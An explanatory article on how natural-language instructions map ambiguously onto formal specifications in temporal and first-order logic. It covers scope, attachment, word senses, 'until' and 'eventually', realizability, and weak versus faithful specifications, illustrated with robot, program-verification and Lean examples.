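# Ambiguity and unstated intent in translating natural-language instructions into formal specifications

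## What does it mean to turn an instruction into a formula?

A formal specification is a logical formula that describes required behaviour exactly enough for a machine to check. Engineers write specifications for robots, chips, network protocols and programs, and mathematicians write theorem statements in much the same way for software that checks proofs. Some programs can search for a plan that satisfies a formula, and others can try to prove that a design never violates it. Most people state what they want in ordinary language, so someone has to translate it into a formula. Trained engineers used to do this, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do a good deal of it. Here, a translator is any person or system that turns a natural-language instruction into a formula.

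Turning an instruction into a formula is difficult because it requires an exactness that instructions usually lack. One sentence can fit several formulas that permit different behaviour, and a speaker can leave out a condition that they would insist on if asked. Much of the work on robots and hardware uses formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

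### Traces and four operators

LTL describes behaviour through atomic propositions, which are simple statements, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", that are either true or false at a given moment. The designer chooses the propositions, and a trace is a sequence of states, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, follow a mobile robot around a floor plan, and the trace of one trip begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. The robot leaves its charging station, crosses the lab and enters the kitchen, staying within wifi range throughout. The trace leaves out everything else about the trip, such as the robot's speed, its exact route and whether it knocked over a chair, unless the designer included propositions for them.

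Traces in standard LTL are infinite, which suits systems that run indefinitely. Formulas combine propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four operators about time:

| Formula | Name | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at step i + 1 |
| F p | eventually | p holds at step i or some later step |
| G p | always | p holds at step i and every later step |
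| p U q | until | q holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. Of the last three operators, until is the basic one. F p is shorthand for "true U p", and G p is shorthand for ¬F¬p, meaning that p never fails. The U in the table is strong until, which requires q to happen. Weak until, written p W q, also allows p to hold forever without q happening.

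Operators nest. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, give the example of two processes that share a resource. Process 0 makes requests r0 and receives grants g0, process 1 likewise, and the specification is

G(r0 → F g0) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G¬(g0 ∧ g1).

Suppose a specification requires that every request eventually leads to a grant and that two processes never hold grants at the same time. It permits a grant that nobody requested and a wait of a million steps between a request and its grant, even though it looks complete.

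What a formula requires can depend on what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever some proposition changes, and they note that others sample the robot's position at fixed intervals. The formula G(kitchen → X room), for "visit the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen", is sensible if each step is a move to a new place. If a step is a tenth of a second, it requires the robot to be in the meeting room a tenth of a second after any moment in the kitchen.

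Signal temporal logic (STL) applies LTL-like operators to real-valued signals, such as a robot's distance from a door, and adds time bounds. An STL formula can require the robot to come within a metre of the door at some time in the next 10 seconds.

### "Go to the kitchen"

Let k stand for "the robot is in the kitchen". An obvious translation of "go to the kitchen" is F k: the robot is there at some step. Another is F G k: from some step on, the robot is there for good. Between them lies G F k, under which the robot keeps coming back. Each is a candidate formula, meaning a formula that someone proposes as the translation, whether or not it deserves the job. Three traces pull them apart (each continues forever in the pattern shown):

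| Trace | F k | G F k | F G k |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, kitchen, hall, hall, hall, … | satisfied | violated | violated |
| hall, kitchen, hall, kitchen, hall, … | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| hall, kitchen, kitchen, kitchen, … | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The trace in which the robot briefly enters the kitchen and then leaves for good is a distinguishing trace for F k and F G k, because it satisfies F k and violates F G k. No trace does the reverse, since a robot that ends up in the kitchen permanently has been in the kitchen at some step. Logicians say that F G k entails F k. Two formulas are equivalent when each entails the other, and the choice between them then makes no difference to behaviour, even if they look different.

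The right formula depends on why the speaker wants the robot in the kitchen. A robot sent to fetch a glass has to come back, while one sent there because it was in the way should stay. English can mark the difference, but only with odd wording that someone who wants a robot out of the way wouldn't use. For example, *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020) includes a small grammar for generating robot commands, which expresses the F G pattern as "at some point, start to" do something "and keep doing it".

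A formula's meaning also depends on whether traces are finite or infinite. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues quizzed students and researchers on LTL and its finite-trace variant. One question was whether G F a and F G a, which differ on infinite traces, are equivalent on finite ones. They are, because both then mean "a holds at the last step". So a modelling choice that the instruction doesn't mention can determine whether two candidate formulas differ.

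Longer errands leave more room for ambiguity. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, considers a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the fridge, with the formula F(k ∧ F f), where k means "in the kitchen" and f means "at the fridge". The formula allows the robot to visit the fridge before the kitchen. It also allows both propositions to be true at a single step, which can easily happen if the fridge is in the kitchen. Replacing the inner F f with X F f requires a later fridge visit but still allows an earlier one. Whether allowing these behaviors is a mistake depends on what the user cares about.

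### Intent as a set of behaviours

A user's intent here means the set of behaviours they would accept if shown them. A formula also defines a set of behaviours, the traces that satisfy it. The formula is faithful if the two sets are the same.

A formula can therefore be unfaithful by admitting behaviour that the user would reject, by excluding behaviour that the user would accept, or by doing both. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For the robot fetching a glass, F G k is unsound because it rules out the return trip. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give an example of incompleteness. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that ignores its input and returns an empty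 list satisfies it. Incompleteness is probably the worse failure in practice, because an over-strict formula tends to leave the planner with no plan or a visibly silly one, while the loophole in an over-permissive formula can go unnoticed for years until some system uses it.

The definition refers to what the user *would* accept, so the user need not have thought of the behaviour beforehand. Someone who asks for a sorted list has probably never imagined getting an empty one back, but would reject it immediately. However, this makes intent hypothetical, and the user may have no settled answer for some behaviours.

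It may also be impossible to write a faithful formula with the available propositions. Quartey points out that physically different scenes can share one symbolic description. For example, "the book is on the table" is true wherever on the table the book lies. If a user wants the book well away from the edge, no combination of operators can express that without a proposition for it.

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 papers on automatic translation into formal languages and proposed a looser definition. They define formalization relative to an equivalence criterion, which determines when a text and a formula mean the same thing. Requiring the formula to match the user's intent is a very demanding criterion. Because no program can compute what a piece of English means to its speaker, they add a validation criterion,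 a computable substitute for the equivalence criterion. The distinction matters when reading accuracy figures. When Cosler and colleagues scored their system, for instance, they counted a translation as correct only if it matched the meaning intended by the expert who wrote the sentence, and gave no credit for another defensible reading.

### Five ways to miss

Formulas miss intent for several different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

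An instruction is ambiguous when its words allow two or more distinct meanings, or readings. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. The alternatives are few and definite, so a user who sees both can pick one.

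An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something that matters to the user without offering a fixed list of readings. In Tumova and colleagues' tutorial, for example, a robot must keep off an epoxy floor. A user who says "go to the kitchen" and forgets to mention the floor has given an unambiguous instruction, but no parse of it can recover the missing constraint.

Vague words have a fairly clear meaning but no clear boundary. "Stay at a safe distance from people" translates easily into G safe, and Tumova and colleagues give being at a safe distance from a human as an example of an atomic proposition. The difficulty is in defining that proposition, since two translators could write the same formula with one meaning half a metre and the other meaning three.

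Sometimes a translator gets a clear sentence wrong. Greenman and colleagues asked people to formalize "Red is on exactly once", and some wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it allows red to have been on earlier too. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). No reading of "exactly once" supports the faulty formula, so differing candidate formulas do not by themselves show that a sentence is ambiguous. Greenman and colleagues use a separate label, "Reasonable Variant", for answers that fit an unintended reading of the English.

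Finally, the user may not have decided what they want. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the kitchen table before guests arrive and has given no thought to the half-finished jigsaw on it. If they saw a video of the robot packing the jigsaw away and were asked whether this was what they wanted, they might have no answer, or their answer might change from day to day. Until they decide, they have no intent about the jigsaw for the formula to match.

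The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. One can argue that "go to the kitchen" is ambiguous between F k and F G k, or that it has one meaning and leaves open what happens after arrival. The useful test is whether the words themselves supply the alternatives, since that determines whether a translator could hope to list them.

Mathematicians face similar problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written for the proof assistant Lean, and sorts the translation failures found in it into three levels. At the "translation" level, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, but the formalizer mistranslated it. At the "underspecified" level, the informal statement left out detail, often the exclusion of a trivial case that every reader would know to rule out. At the "source" level, the informal text was not what its author intended,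 so even a perfectly accurate translation would repeat the error. Contributors have fixed 291 such failures, and two kinds of translation-level error account for 83% of them. That share probably won't apply to instructions people give robots, because published mathematics is about as careful as natural language gets.

Formalizing can also change the question. Erdős Problem 978, from the collection, originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. After several attempts to formalize it, the informal problem itself gained extra hypotheses, including that a number k in the statement is not a power of two.

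### What a checker compares

A model checker determines whether the traces of a modelled system satisfy a formula, a synthesis tool constructs behaviour to satisfy a formula, and a proof assistant checks every inference in a proof of a stated theorem. None of them takes the original instruction as input. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes three tasks. Formalization is choosing the definitions, verification is establishing that the program meets them, and validation is assessing whether they capture what someone requested. A successful proof completes the verification but does not advance the validation. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a robot system that commits to one formula too early can satisfy that formula and still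 act against the user's wishes.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured this. Other researchers disabled the part of the code that discards repeated requests, and the broken version still passed verification.

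In mathematics, the mistake is often in a definition. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example in which a library defines IsPrime to mean "prime and greater than 3". Lean will then accept a correct proof that every IsPrime number leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, and a reader who trusts the name will overlook the exceptions 2 and 3. *h1* (2026) reports a real example involving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which spaces count as a four-dimensional sphere. The version in the Formal Conjectures collection omitted the Hausdorff condition, a standard requirement that any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods. Without it, the statement also covered spaces that topologists did not intend to include, and one of them yielded a Lean-checked counterexample. The counterexample validly refuted the formal statement, but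 not the conjecture itself.

Some checks on a specification don't require knowing what was intended. Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one for each. Their tool proves weakness by finding a second program that also verifies but gives a different answer. For a method meant to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder, the specification required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returns 0 passed. People do not reliably spot weak specifications. Among 218 specifications labelled by hand, the tool's evidence overturned 20 labels, and in 19 of those cases people had labelled a weak specification strong.

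Strength is a different property from faithfulness. Amster and colleagues show a contract for removing the front element of an array that actually describes removing the last one. The contract completely determines the contents of the output, but gets them wrong. A faithful specification can also be weak, because a user who would be happy with any route to the kitchen wants a specification that allows many behaviours.

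Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. A formal specification splits this gap into two parts. Verification can show that the program satisfies the formula, but not that the formula captures what the user meant. Lahiri argues that the only oracle for the second question is the user. The user does have that authority, but a person reading a formula is an unreliable judge. Expert reviewers had approved a specification for finding the common elements of two lists that required only that every element of the result appear in both. An empty result always satisfies this requirement, even when the lists share elements. An automated check against examples of inputs and correct outputs exposed the fault, but those examples also depend on intent, because someone first had to decide which outputs were correct.

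## Why can one sentence have several non-equivalent formulas?

Brackets in a formula show what each operator applies to, whereas English relies on word order, commas and intonation, which leave much of this unclear. Words such as "not", "every" and "while" govern part of a sentence, called their scope, and a listener has to work out where it ends. A modifier such as "while avoiding A" can often attach to more than one phrase. The same sentence can therefore match several bracketings that permit different behaviour. Words with more than one sense add further formulas.

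### "Never visit both A and B"

Let a mean "the robot is in A" and b mean "the robot is in B". Three formulas are plausible translations of "never visit both A and B". In the two traces below, ∅ is a state where the robot is in neither place.

| Formula | What it forbids | {a}, {b}, ∅, ∅, … | {a}, ∅, ∅, ∅, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| G¬(a ∧ b) | being in A and B at once | satisfied | satisfied |
| ¬(F a ∧ F b) | visiting both during the run | violated | satisfied |
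| G¬a ∧ G¬b | visiting either | violated | violated |

Each formula in the table is strictly stronger than the one above it. A robot that never enters A and never enters B cannot have visited both, so G¬a ∧ G¬b entails ¬(F a ∧ F b). A robot that does not visit both during the run cannot be in both at the same step, so ¬(F a ∧ F b) entails G¬(a ∧ b). The traces show that neither converse holds. Going to A and then to B satisfies G¬(a ∧ b) but violates ¬(F a ∧ F b). Going only to A satisfies ¬(F a ∧ F b) but violates G¬a ∧ G¬b.

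The role of scope is easier to see if all three formulas use the same symbols. Since G¬p means the same as ¬F p, they can be written as ¬F(a ∧ b), ¬(F a ∧ F b) and ¬F a ∧ ¬F b. The "and" is inside "eventually" in the first formula, outside "eventually" but inside "not" in the second, and outside both in the third.

Which formula is plausible depends on what A and B are. If they are separate rooms, a robot can't be in both at once, so G¬(a ∧ b) rules out no plans. If they are overlapping zones, such as a steep slope and a patch with no radio signal, that formula may be exactly what the speaker wants. G¬a ∧ G¬b is an unlikely reading if the sentence contains "both", because someone who wanted it would probably say "either". Without "both", as in "never visit A and B", it becomes a plausible reading.

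The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same choice in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), which concerned a law that lets judges ignore the mandatory minimum sentence for some drug offences. One condition is that the defendant "does not have" A, B, and C, where A is more than four criminal-history points, B is a previous three-point offence and C is a previous two-point violent offence. Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years in prison, had A and B but not C. He met the condition if it meant ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C), but not if it meant ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C. Four federal appeals courts had adopted the second, stricter reading, and three had adopted the first.

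The U.S. Supreme Court held that the grammar permits both readings, and chose the stricter one based on the content of the conditions. It reasoned that anyone with a three-point offence and a two-point offence already has five points, so under Pulsifer's reading, condition A would make no difference to who qualified. The majority denied that the law was "genuinely ambiguous", because only one reading was possible in context. Under the definition used here, which considers only the words, the law was ambiguous and context resolved the ambiguity.

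### "While avoiding A"

Fushimi and colleagues use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" to illustrate attachment. Write F≤10 for "at some time in the next 10 seconds" and G≤10 for "throughout the next 10 seconds". If "while avoiding A" attaches only to "reach C", the formula is

F≤10 b ∨ (F≤10 c ∧ G≤10 ¬a).

If it attaches to the whole of "reach B or reach C", the formula is

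F≤10 (b ∨ c) ∧ G≤10 ¬a.

Suppose the robot drives straight through A and arrives at B after six seconds. This path satisfies the formula with the narrow attachment, because reaching B in time is enough. It violates the formula with the wide attachment, which forbids entering A whatever the destination. Any path that satisfies the wide formula, by reaching B or C in time and staying out of A, also satisfies the narrow one.

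Another reasonable interpretation is that the robot must avoid A only on its way to C, but neither formula expresses this. Both treat "while" as a plain "and", with the avoidance lasting the full 10 seconds. A robot that reaches C after four seconds and crosses A after seven therefore violates both formulas, unless it also reaches B in time, even though it avoided A on the way to C. Enumerating attachments doesn't produce this interpretation, because the problem lies in the rule for translating "while".

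### "Every", "some" and "all … not"

Sentences with two quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", raise the question of which one governs the other. "Every student passed some exam" can mean

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))),

so that each student passed at least one exam, possibly a different one for each. It can also mean

∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y))),

so that there is a single exam that they all passed. If Ana passed only algebra and Ben passed only biology, and they are the only students, the formula beginning with ∀x is true and the one beginning with ∃y is false.

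Temporal specifications have the same ambiguity because the temporal operators are quantifiers too: G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". Suppose a building has two doors and the requirement is "a door must always be open". G(d1 ∨ d2) requires at least one door to be open at each step, while G d1 ∨ G d2 requires one particular door to be open at every step. A building that alternates which door is open satisfies only G(d1 ∨ d2). That is probably fine if the doors are for ventilation, but less so if they are an escape route that people have learned to use.

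Grammar also permits readings that nobody would intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which on one reading means that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds. A translator that lists every grammatical reading will include some implausible ones like this.

The exam sentence can also have different formulas when everyone agrees on the quantifier order. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, translate it with three different vocabularies. The first has a relation between students and exams, as above. The second has a single predicate, PassedSomeExam(x), so it can't express which exam anyone passed. The third adds grades and defines passing as getting a sufficient grade. Brunello and colleagues argue that comparing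 such formulas directly confuses disagreement about what the sentence means with disagreement about how to represent it. Someone has to specify how the formulas' symbols relate before asking whether the formulas are equivalent.

A sentence that combines "all" with "not" can have two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites "All that glitters is not gold", which can mean that some glittering things aren't gold or that none are. Similarly, if a programmer documents a function with "all entries are not null", where null marks a missing value, this could mean that every entry has a value or only that at least one does. The list [null, 3] satisfies only the second reading. An empty list satisfies only the first, because it has no missing values but also no entry with a value. So neither formula entails the other, although the first does entail the second on any non-empty list.

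### What a group can guarantee

Specifications for systems with several agents add another place for scope to vary. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G p, meaning that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that keeps p true whatever all the other agents do. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give the sentence "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". For three rovers, with h1 meaning that rover 1 is in a hazardous area and so on, each rover might have this power alone:

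⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G¬h1 ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G¬h2 ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ G¬h3.

Or they might have it only as a team:

⟨⟨1, 2, 3⟩⟩ G(¬h1 ∧ ¬h2 ∧ ¬h3).

If each rover can protect itself whatever the others do, the team can protect everyone, because each rover can follow its own safe strategy. The converse is false, since rovers on a narrow ledge may all stay safe if they cooperate, even though any of them could push another off. A verifier that checks only the team formula could therefore approve a design in which one faulty rover endangers the rest.

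The dataset's version of the team formula above replaces h1, h2 and h3 with a single proposition, "in hazardous area", so the dataset's two formulas differ in vocabulary as well as in grouping. Aruta and colleagues treat both readings as correct and require a translator to produce both. One could object that "every rover … it" fairly clearly refers to the rovers one by one. The team reading is much easier to get from "the rovers can guarantee that they will never enter a hazardous area". Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "the politicians lifted the piano" can describe one lift by the group or a separate lift by each politician.

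### Words with more than one sense

Sometimes a sentence's structure is clear but a single word is ambiguous. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, point out that people use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are not negative. They count x > 0 and x ≥ 0 as equally faithful translations of "x is positive". The two formulas differ only at zero, but programmers often make mistakes there, so a test may well include that value.

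In Lahiri's "remove duplicates" example, [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes either [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], depending on what counts as a duplicate. The first output is correct if a duplicate is a surplus copy, and the second if it is any item that appears more than once. Unlike the senses of "positive", these two conflict whenever the input contains a repeated number, because the output must include that number under the first and omit it under the second.

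Lahiri notes that a language model will typically write code that keeps one copy. To specify the other sense, he gives a postcondition, a condition that must hold when the program finishes. It requires that a number be in the output if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. This settles the sense of the word by ruling out [1, 2, 3, 4], but the specification is still incomplete. It allows [4, 3, 1], and even [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't restrict the order of the output or how often a number may occur in it.

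### How readings multiply and collapse

Independent choices multiply. Suppose a user asks a program to remove duplicates from [0, 1, 2, 2] and return the positive numbers. Two choices about word senses give four different outputs:

| | "Positive" excludes 0 | "Positive" includes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1, 2] | [0, 1, 2] |
| Drop every repeated number | [1] | [0, 1] |

An instruction with n two-way choices can have up to 2ⁿ formulas. A page of requirements could easily contain ten such choices, which give up to 1,024 formulas. The number can be lower because one part of an instruction may make a choice elsewhere irrelevant. If "never visit A and B" comes with "stay out of A", then G¬(a ∧ b) and ¬(F a ∧ F b) add nothing to G¬a, so choosing between them no longer matters and the three candidates are reduced to two.

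Attachment choices depend on each other, so they are counted differently. When neighbouring parts are joined two at a time, there are two ways to bracket three parts, five ways to bracket four, 14 for five and 42 for six. Fushimi and colleagues tested two four-part instructions that differ only in one connective. One tells the robot to reach B within 10 seconds, "and then" C within 15, "and then" D within 5, and ends with "while avoiding A". The other replaces the second "and then" with "or". The table shows what each bracketing requires, with A standing for "while avoiding A".

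| Bracketing | With "and then" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|
| B (C (D A)) | avoid A after reaching C | after B, avoid A only if going to D |
| B ((C D) A) | avoid A after reaching B | after B, avoid A on the way to C or D |
| (B (C D)) A | avoid A throughout | avoid A throughout, and visit B first |
| ((B C) D) A | avoid A throughout | avoid A throughout, but B is optional if going to D |
| (B C) (D A) | avoid A after reaching C | go to B and then C, or straight to D avoiding A |

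With "and then", the five bracketings yield only three requirements, in which the avoidance lasts 5, 20 or 30 seconds depending on where the phrase attaches. Some brackets make no difference, because doing B and then C, followed by D, is the same as doing B, followed by C and then D, much as (1 + 2) + 3 equals 1 + (2 + 3). When an instruction mixes "and then" with "or", all five bracketings stay distinct, just as brackets matter when arithmetic mixes plus and times. Fushimi and colleagues built a method that keeps several parses and merges those with equivalent formulas. It returned three formulas for the "and then" instruction and five for the mixed one, but only one for seven of their 12 test instructions. Counting parses can therefore overstate an instruction's ambiguity, which is better measured by counting non-equivalent formulas.

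### Ambiguous, or merely general?

Some sentences fit many behaviours without being ambiguous. An aunt can be a mother's sister or a father's sister, but "aunt" has one meaning that covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such expressions sense-general. "Reach B or C" is likewise general about the destination, and the single formula F(b ∨ c) captures it. A translator would be wrong to offer F b and F c as two readings. The broad formula is the faithful translation of a general sentence, and any reason for narrowing it has to come from outside the sentence.

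A sentence can describe two different situations without being ambiguous, as the linguists Zwicky and Sadock warn in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*. They collected tests that linguists use to identify ambiguity. One is whether a speaker can assert and deny the same word of something without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverbank, whereas "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone.

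This test helps with "remove duplicates". "She removed the duplicates, but she didn't remove the duplicates: there's still a 2 in the list" is awkward but makes sense, which suggests a real ambiguity. If she kept one copy of each number, keeping the earlier 2 gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and keeping the later one gives [1, 3, 2, 4]. But "She removed the duplicates, but she didn't remove the duplicates: she kept the later 2" sounds like a contradiction, so the phrase is general about which copy survives, even though two programs that follow it could return different lists.

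The test also suggests that "go to the kitchen" means F k and is not ambiguous between F k and F G k, because "The robot went to the kitchen, but it didn't go to the kitchen: it left again" sounds contradictory. If so, a speaker who wants the robot to stay there has left that requirement unstated.

Other tests apply one expression to two cases and check whether its meaning can change between them. In Zwicky and Sadock's example "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches", either both men ate quickly or both threw their food to the ground. The sentence can't mean that one man ate and the other threw his food, except as a joke, so "tossed down" is ambiguous. A general word such as "aunt" does allow a mixture, so "Ann visited her aunt, and so did Bob" is acceptable even if Ann's aunt is her mother's sister and Bob's is his father's.

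This kind of test fails when one reading entails the other, as in most of the scope examples above. "Dog" can mean any canine or specifically a male one. Suppose Harold saw a female dog, his friend saw a male one, and the friend reports, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold". The report is true because both of them saw a dog in the broad sense, so its truth doesn't show that the meaning changed halfway through. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that in such cases the test will always make the expression look general, whether it is or not.

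Some linguists doubt that quantifier order creates a real ambiguity. If all the students passed the same exam, then each student passed some exam, so perhaps "every student passed some exam" has only the broader meaning, with the shared exam as a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection, which Pietroski and Hornstein raised in 2002, but also gives evidence against it. In "I'm happy that every man met two women and Jim is too", the quantifiers apparently must have the same scope for the speaker and for Jim. Putting the sentence under "happy that" probably helps because it blocks the entailment, since someone can be happy that every man met the same two women without being happy about the weaker fact that every man met two women.

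The tests are also controversial for polysemous words, which have several related senses. "Positive" and "duplicate" are plausible examples. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* describes the objection that the tests fail for such words. Small changes in phrasing can also alter the result. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd because it treats the dissertation as both a set of ideas and a stack of paper, but the oddness mostly disappears with "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises running several tests in disputed cases and treating the results with care.

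## What do "until", "eventually" and "if ever" leave open?

Two people can bracket a sentence in the same way and still disagree about when things must happen. Most of the small English words for timing fit more than one temporal formula. The obvious translation of "until" can make a specification impossible to meet.

### Waiting for the courier

Suppose someone tells a robot to "wait in the lobby until the courier arrives". Let l mean "the robot is in the lobby", and let c be true only at the step when the courier arrives, which happens at most once. The obvious translation uses strong until, l U c. Weak until gives l W c, which also holds if the courier never comes and the robot waits forever. A third candidate, l U (c ∧ ¬l), also requires the robot to be out of the lobby when the courier arrives. The table also includes F c, which requires only that the courier arrive at some point.

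| Trace | l U c | l W c | l U (c ∧ ¬l) | F c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {l}, {l}, {c}, ∅, ∅, … (robot leaves as the courier arrives) | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| {l}, {l}, {l, c}, {l}, {l}, … (robot stays on afterwards) | satisfied | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| {l}, {l}, {l}, {l}, … (courier never arrives) | violated | satisfied | violated | violated |
| {l}, ∅, {c}, ∅, ∅, … (robot leaves too early) | violated | violated | violated | satisfied |

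Whether "until" implies that what comes before it must stop depends on the sentence. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". A robot with a full battery may stay in the dock, but most people would expect the motor to go off at the destination. LTL's U operator never requires its left side to stop being true. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logic*, found that some people trained in LTL think it does, and that others take U to be weak, meaning that its right side need never become true. A few researchers made each mistake. Many of the participants saw the operator written as the word "until", which probably contributed to the mistakes.

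What the formula allows also depends on what c stands for. If c meant "the courier is in the building", it would stay true for the whole visit, and l U (c ∧ ¬l) would let the robot remain in the lobby for nearly as long as the courier stayed.

All three versions with "until" also require the robot to start in the lobby. A robot that is upstairs at step 0 violates l U c immediately, unless the courier arrives at that step. Writing F(l U c), for "at some point, be in the lobby until the courier arrives", doesn't solve this, because F(l U c) is equivalent to F c. At the step when the courier arrives, l U c is true wherever the robot is, because there are no earlier steps left to check, so the robot could spend the whole day upstairs. F(l ∧ ¬c ∧ (l U c)) does require the robot to be in the lobby before the courier arrives, though possibly only one step before.

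### What the robot can guarantee

The formula l U c requires a step at which c holds, so it entails F c. It is equivalent to (l W c) ∧ F c, where the first conjunct describes what the robot does and the second requires the courier to come, which the robot cannot make happen.

Engineers express this problem through realizability. They divide the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. A controller chooses the outputs at each step, based on the inputs so far. A formula is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the inputs are. This is a much stronger requirement than satisfiability, which needs only one trace that satisfies the formula. The first row of the table shows that l U c is satisfiable, but it isn't realizable when c is an input, because no controller can satisfy it if the courier never comes. l W c is realizable, because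 the robot can stay in the lobby.

If a synthesis tool treats c as an input, it will report that no controller exists for l U c. A planner that treats c as something it can bring about may instead return a plan in which the courier arrives on schedule, which is more dangerous than the synthesis tool's report because it looks like success.

Another repair is to assume that the courier comes, by writing F c → (l U c). This formula allows more traces than l W c. If the courier never arrives, a robot that walks off at step 1 satisfies F c → (l U c) but violates l W c. However, a controller that can't see the future can't safely let the robot leave before the courier comes, because the courier might still arrive afterward. Any such controller that guarantees F c → (l U c) therefore also guarantees l W c.

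Replacing strong until with weak until can lose part of the requirement. The formula l W (c ∧ ¬l) no longer requires the robot to leave, since a robot that stays in the lobby forever satisfies it even after the courier has come. It is safer to state the two duties separately, as (l W c) ∧ G(c → X ¬l), which also gives the robot one step to react. Even this realizable version may not be what the speaker wants, because it requires the robot to stay in the lobby forever if the courier never comes.

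### "If x is ever true, y must always be true"

The phrase "if ever" leaves open when the obligation begins. Greenman and colleagues used almost exactly this sentence as a quiz question in *Little Tricky Logic*, with F x → G y as a correct translation. Under that formula, if x happens at any time, y must be true from the very start. The alternative is G(x → G y), which requires y only from the moment x happens. This trace separates them:

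∅, {x, y}, {y}, {y}, …

In this trace, x happens at step 1 and y is true from then on, so the trace satisfies G(x → G y). It violates F x → G y because y was false at step 0. No trace satisfies F x → G y but violates G(x → G y), since if y is true throughout, it is also true from x onwards.

Both versions have sensible uses. "If the aircraft ever crashes, the flight recorder must always be on" needs F x → G y, because a recorder that starts at the moment of the crash is useless. "If the fire alarm ever sounds, the exits must always be open" is more naturally G(x → G y). Dropping the inner G would give G(x → y), which requires the exits to be open only while the alarm is sounding. *Little Tricky Logic* classifies that omission as an error, but G(x → y) might be closer to what a building's owner wants, since G(x → G y) requires the exits to stay open permanently once the alarm has sounded.

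If the fire-exit instruction is translated as F x → G y, a controller that doesn't control the alarm can guarantee the formula only by keeping the exits open from the start and never closing them. Suppose it closes an exit at some step when there has been no alarm. An alarm may still sound later, and if it does, the exits will not have been open throughout. For this controller, F x → G y therefore amounts to G y. A synthesis tool would return this always-open controller without an error message, because the formula is realizable.

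### "Eventually" and "holds"

"Eventually" has one clear meaning in LTL, but that meaning rarely captures everything people want. F p ("eventually p") sets no deadline. On infinite traces, no finite observation can refute it, because p could still happen at the next step. Adding a deadline makes the requirement testable. For example, "p within two steps" is p ∨ X p ∨ X X p, which a tester can check by observing steps 0 to 2.

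F p also doesn't require anything to change. Greenman and colleagues intended "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which is true if the light is already on at step 0. Some respondents wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which requires the light to be off first. *Little Tricky Logic* counts this as a reasonable variant, and rightly, since people don't normally say that a light will turn on when it is already on.

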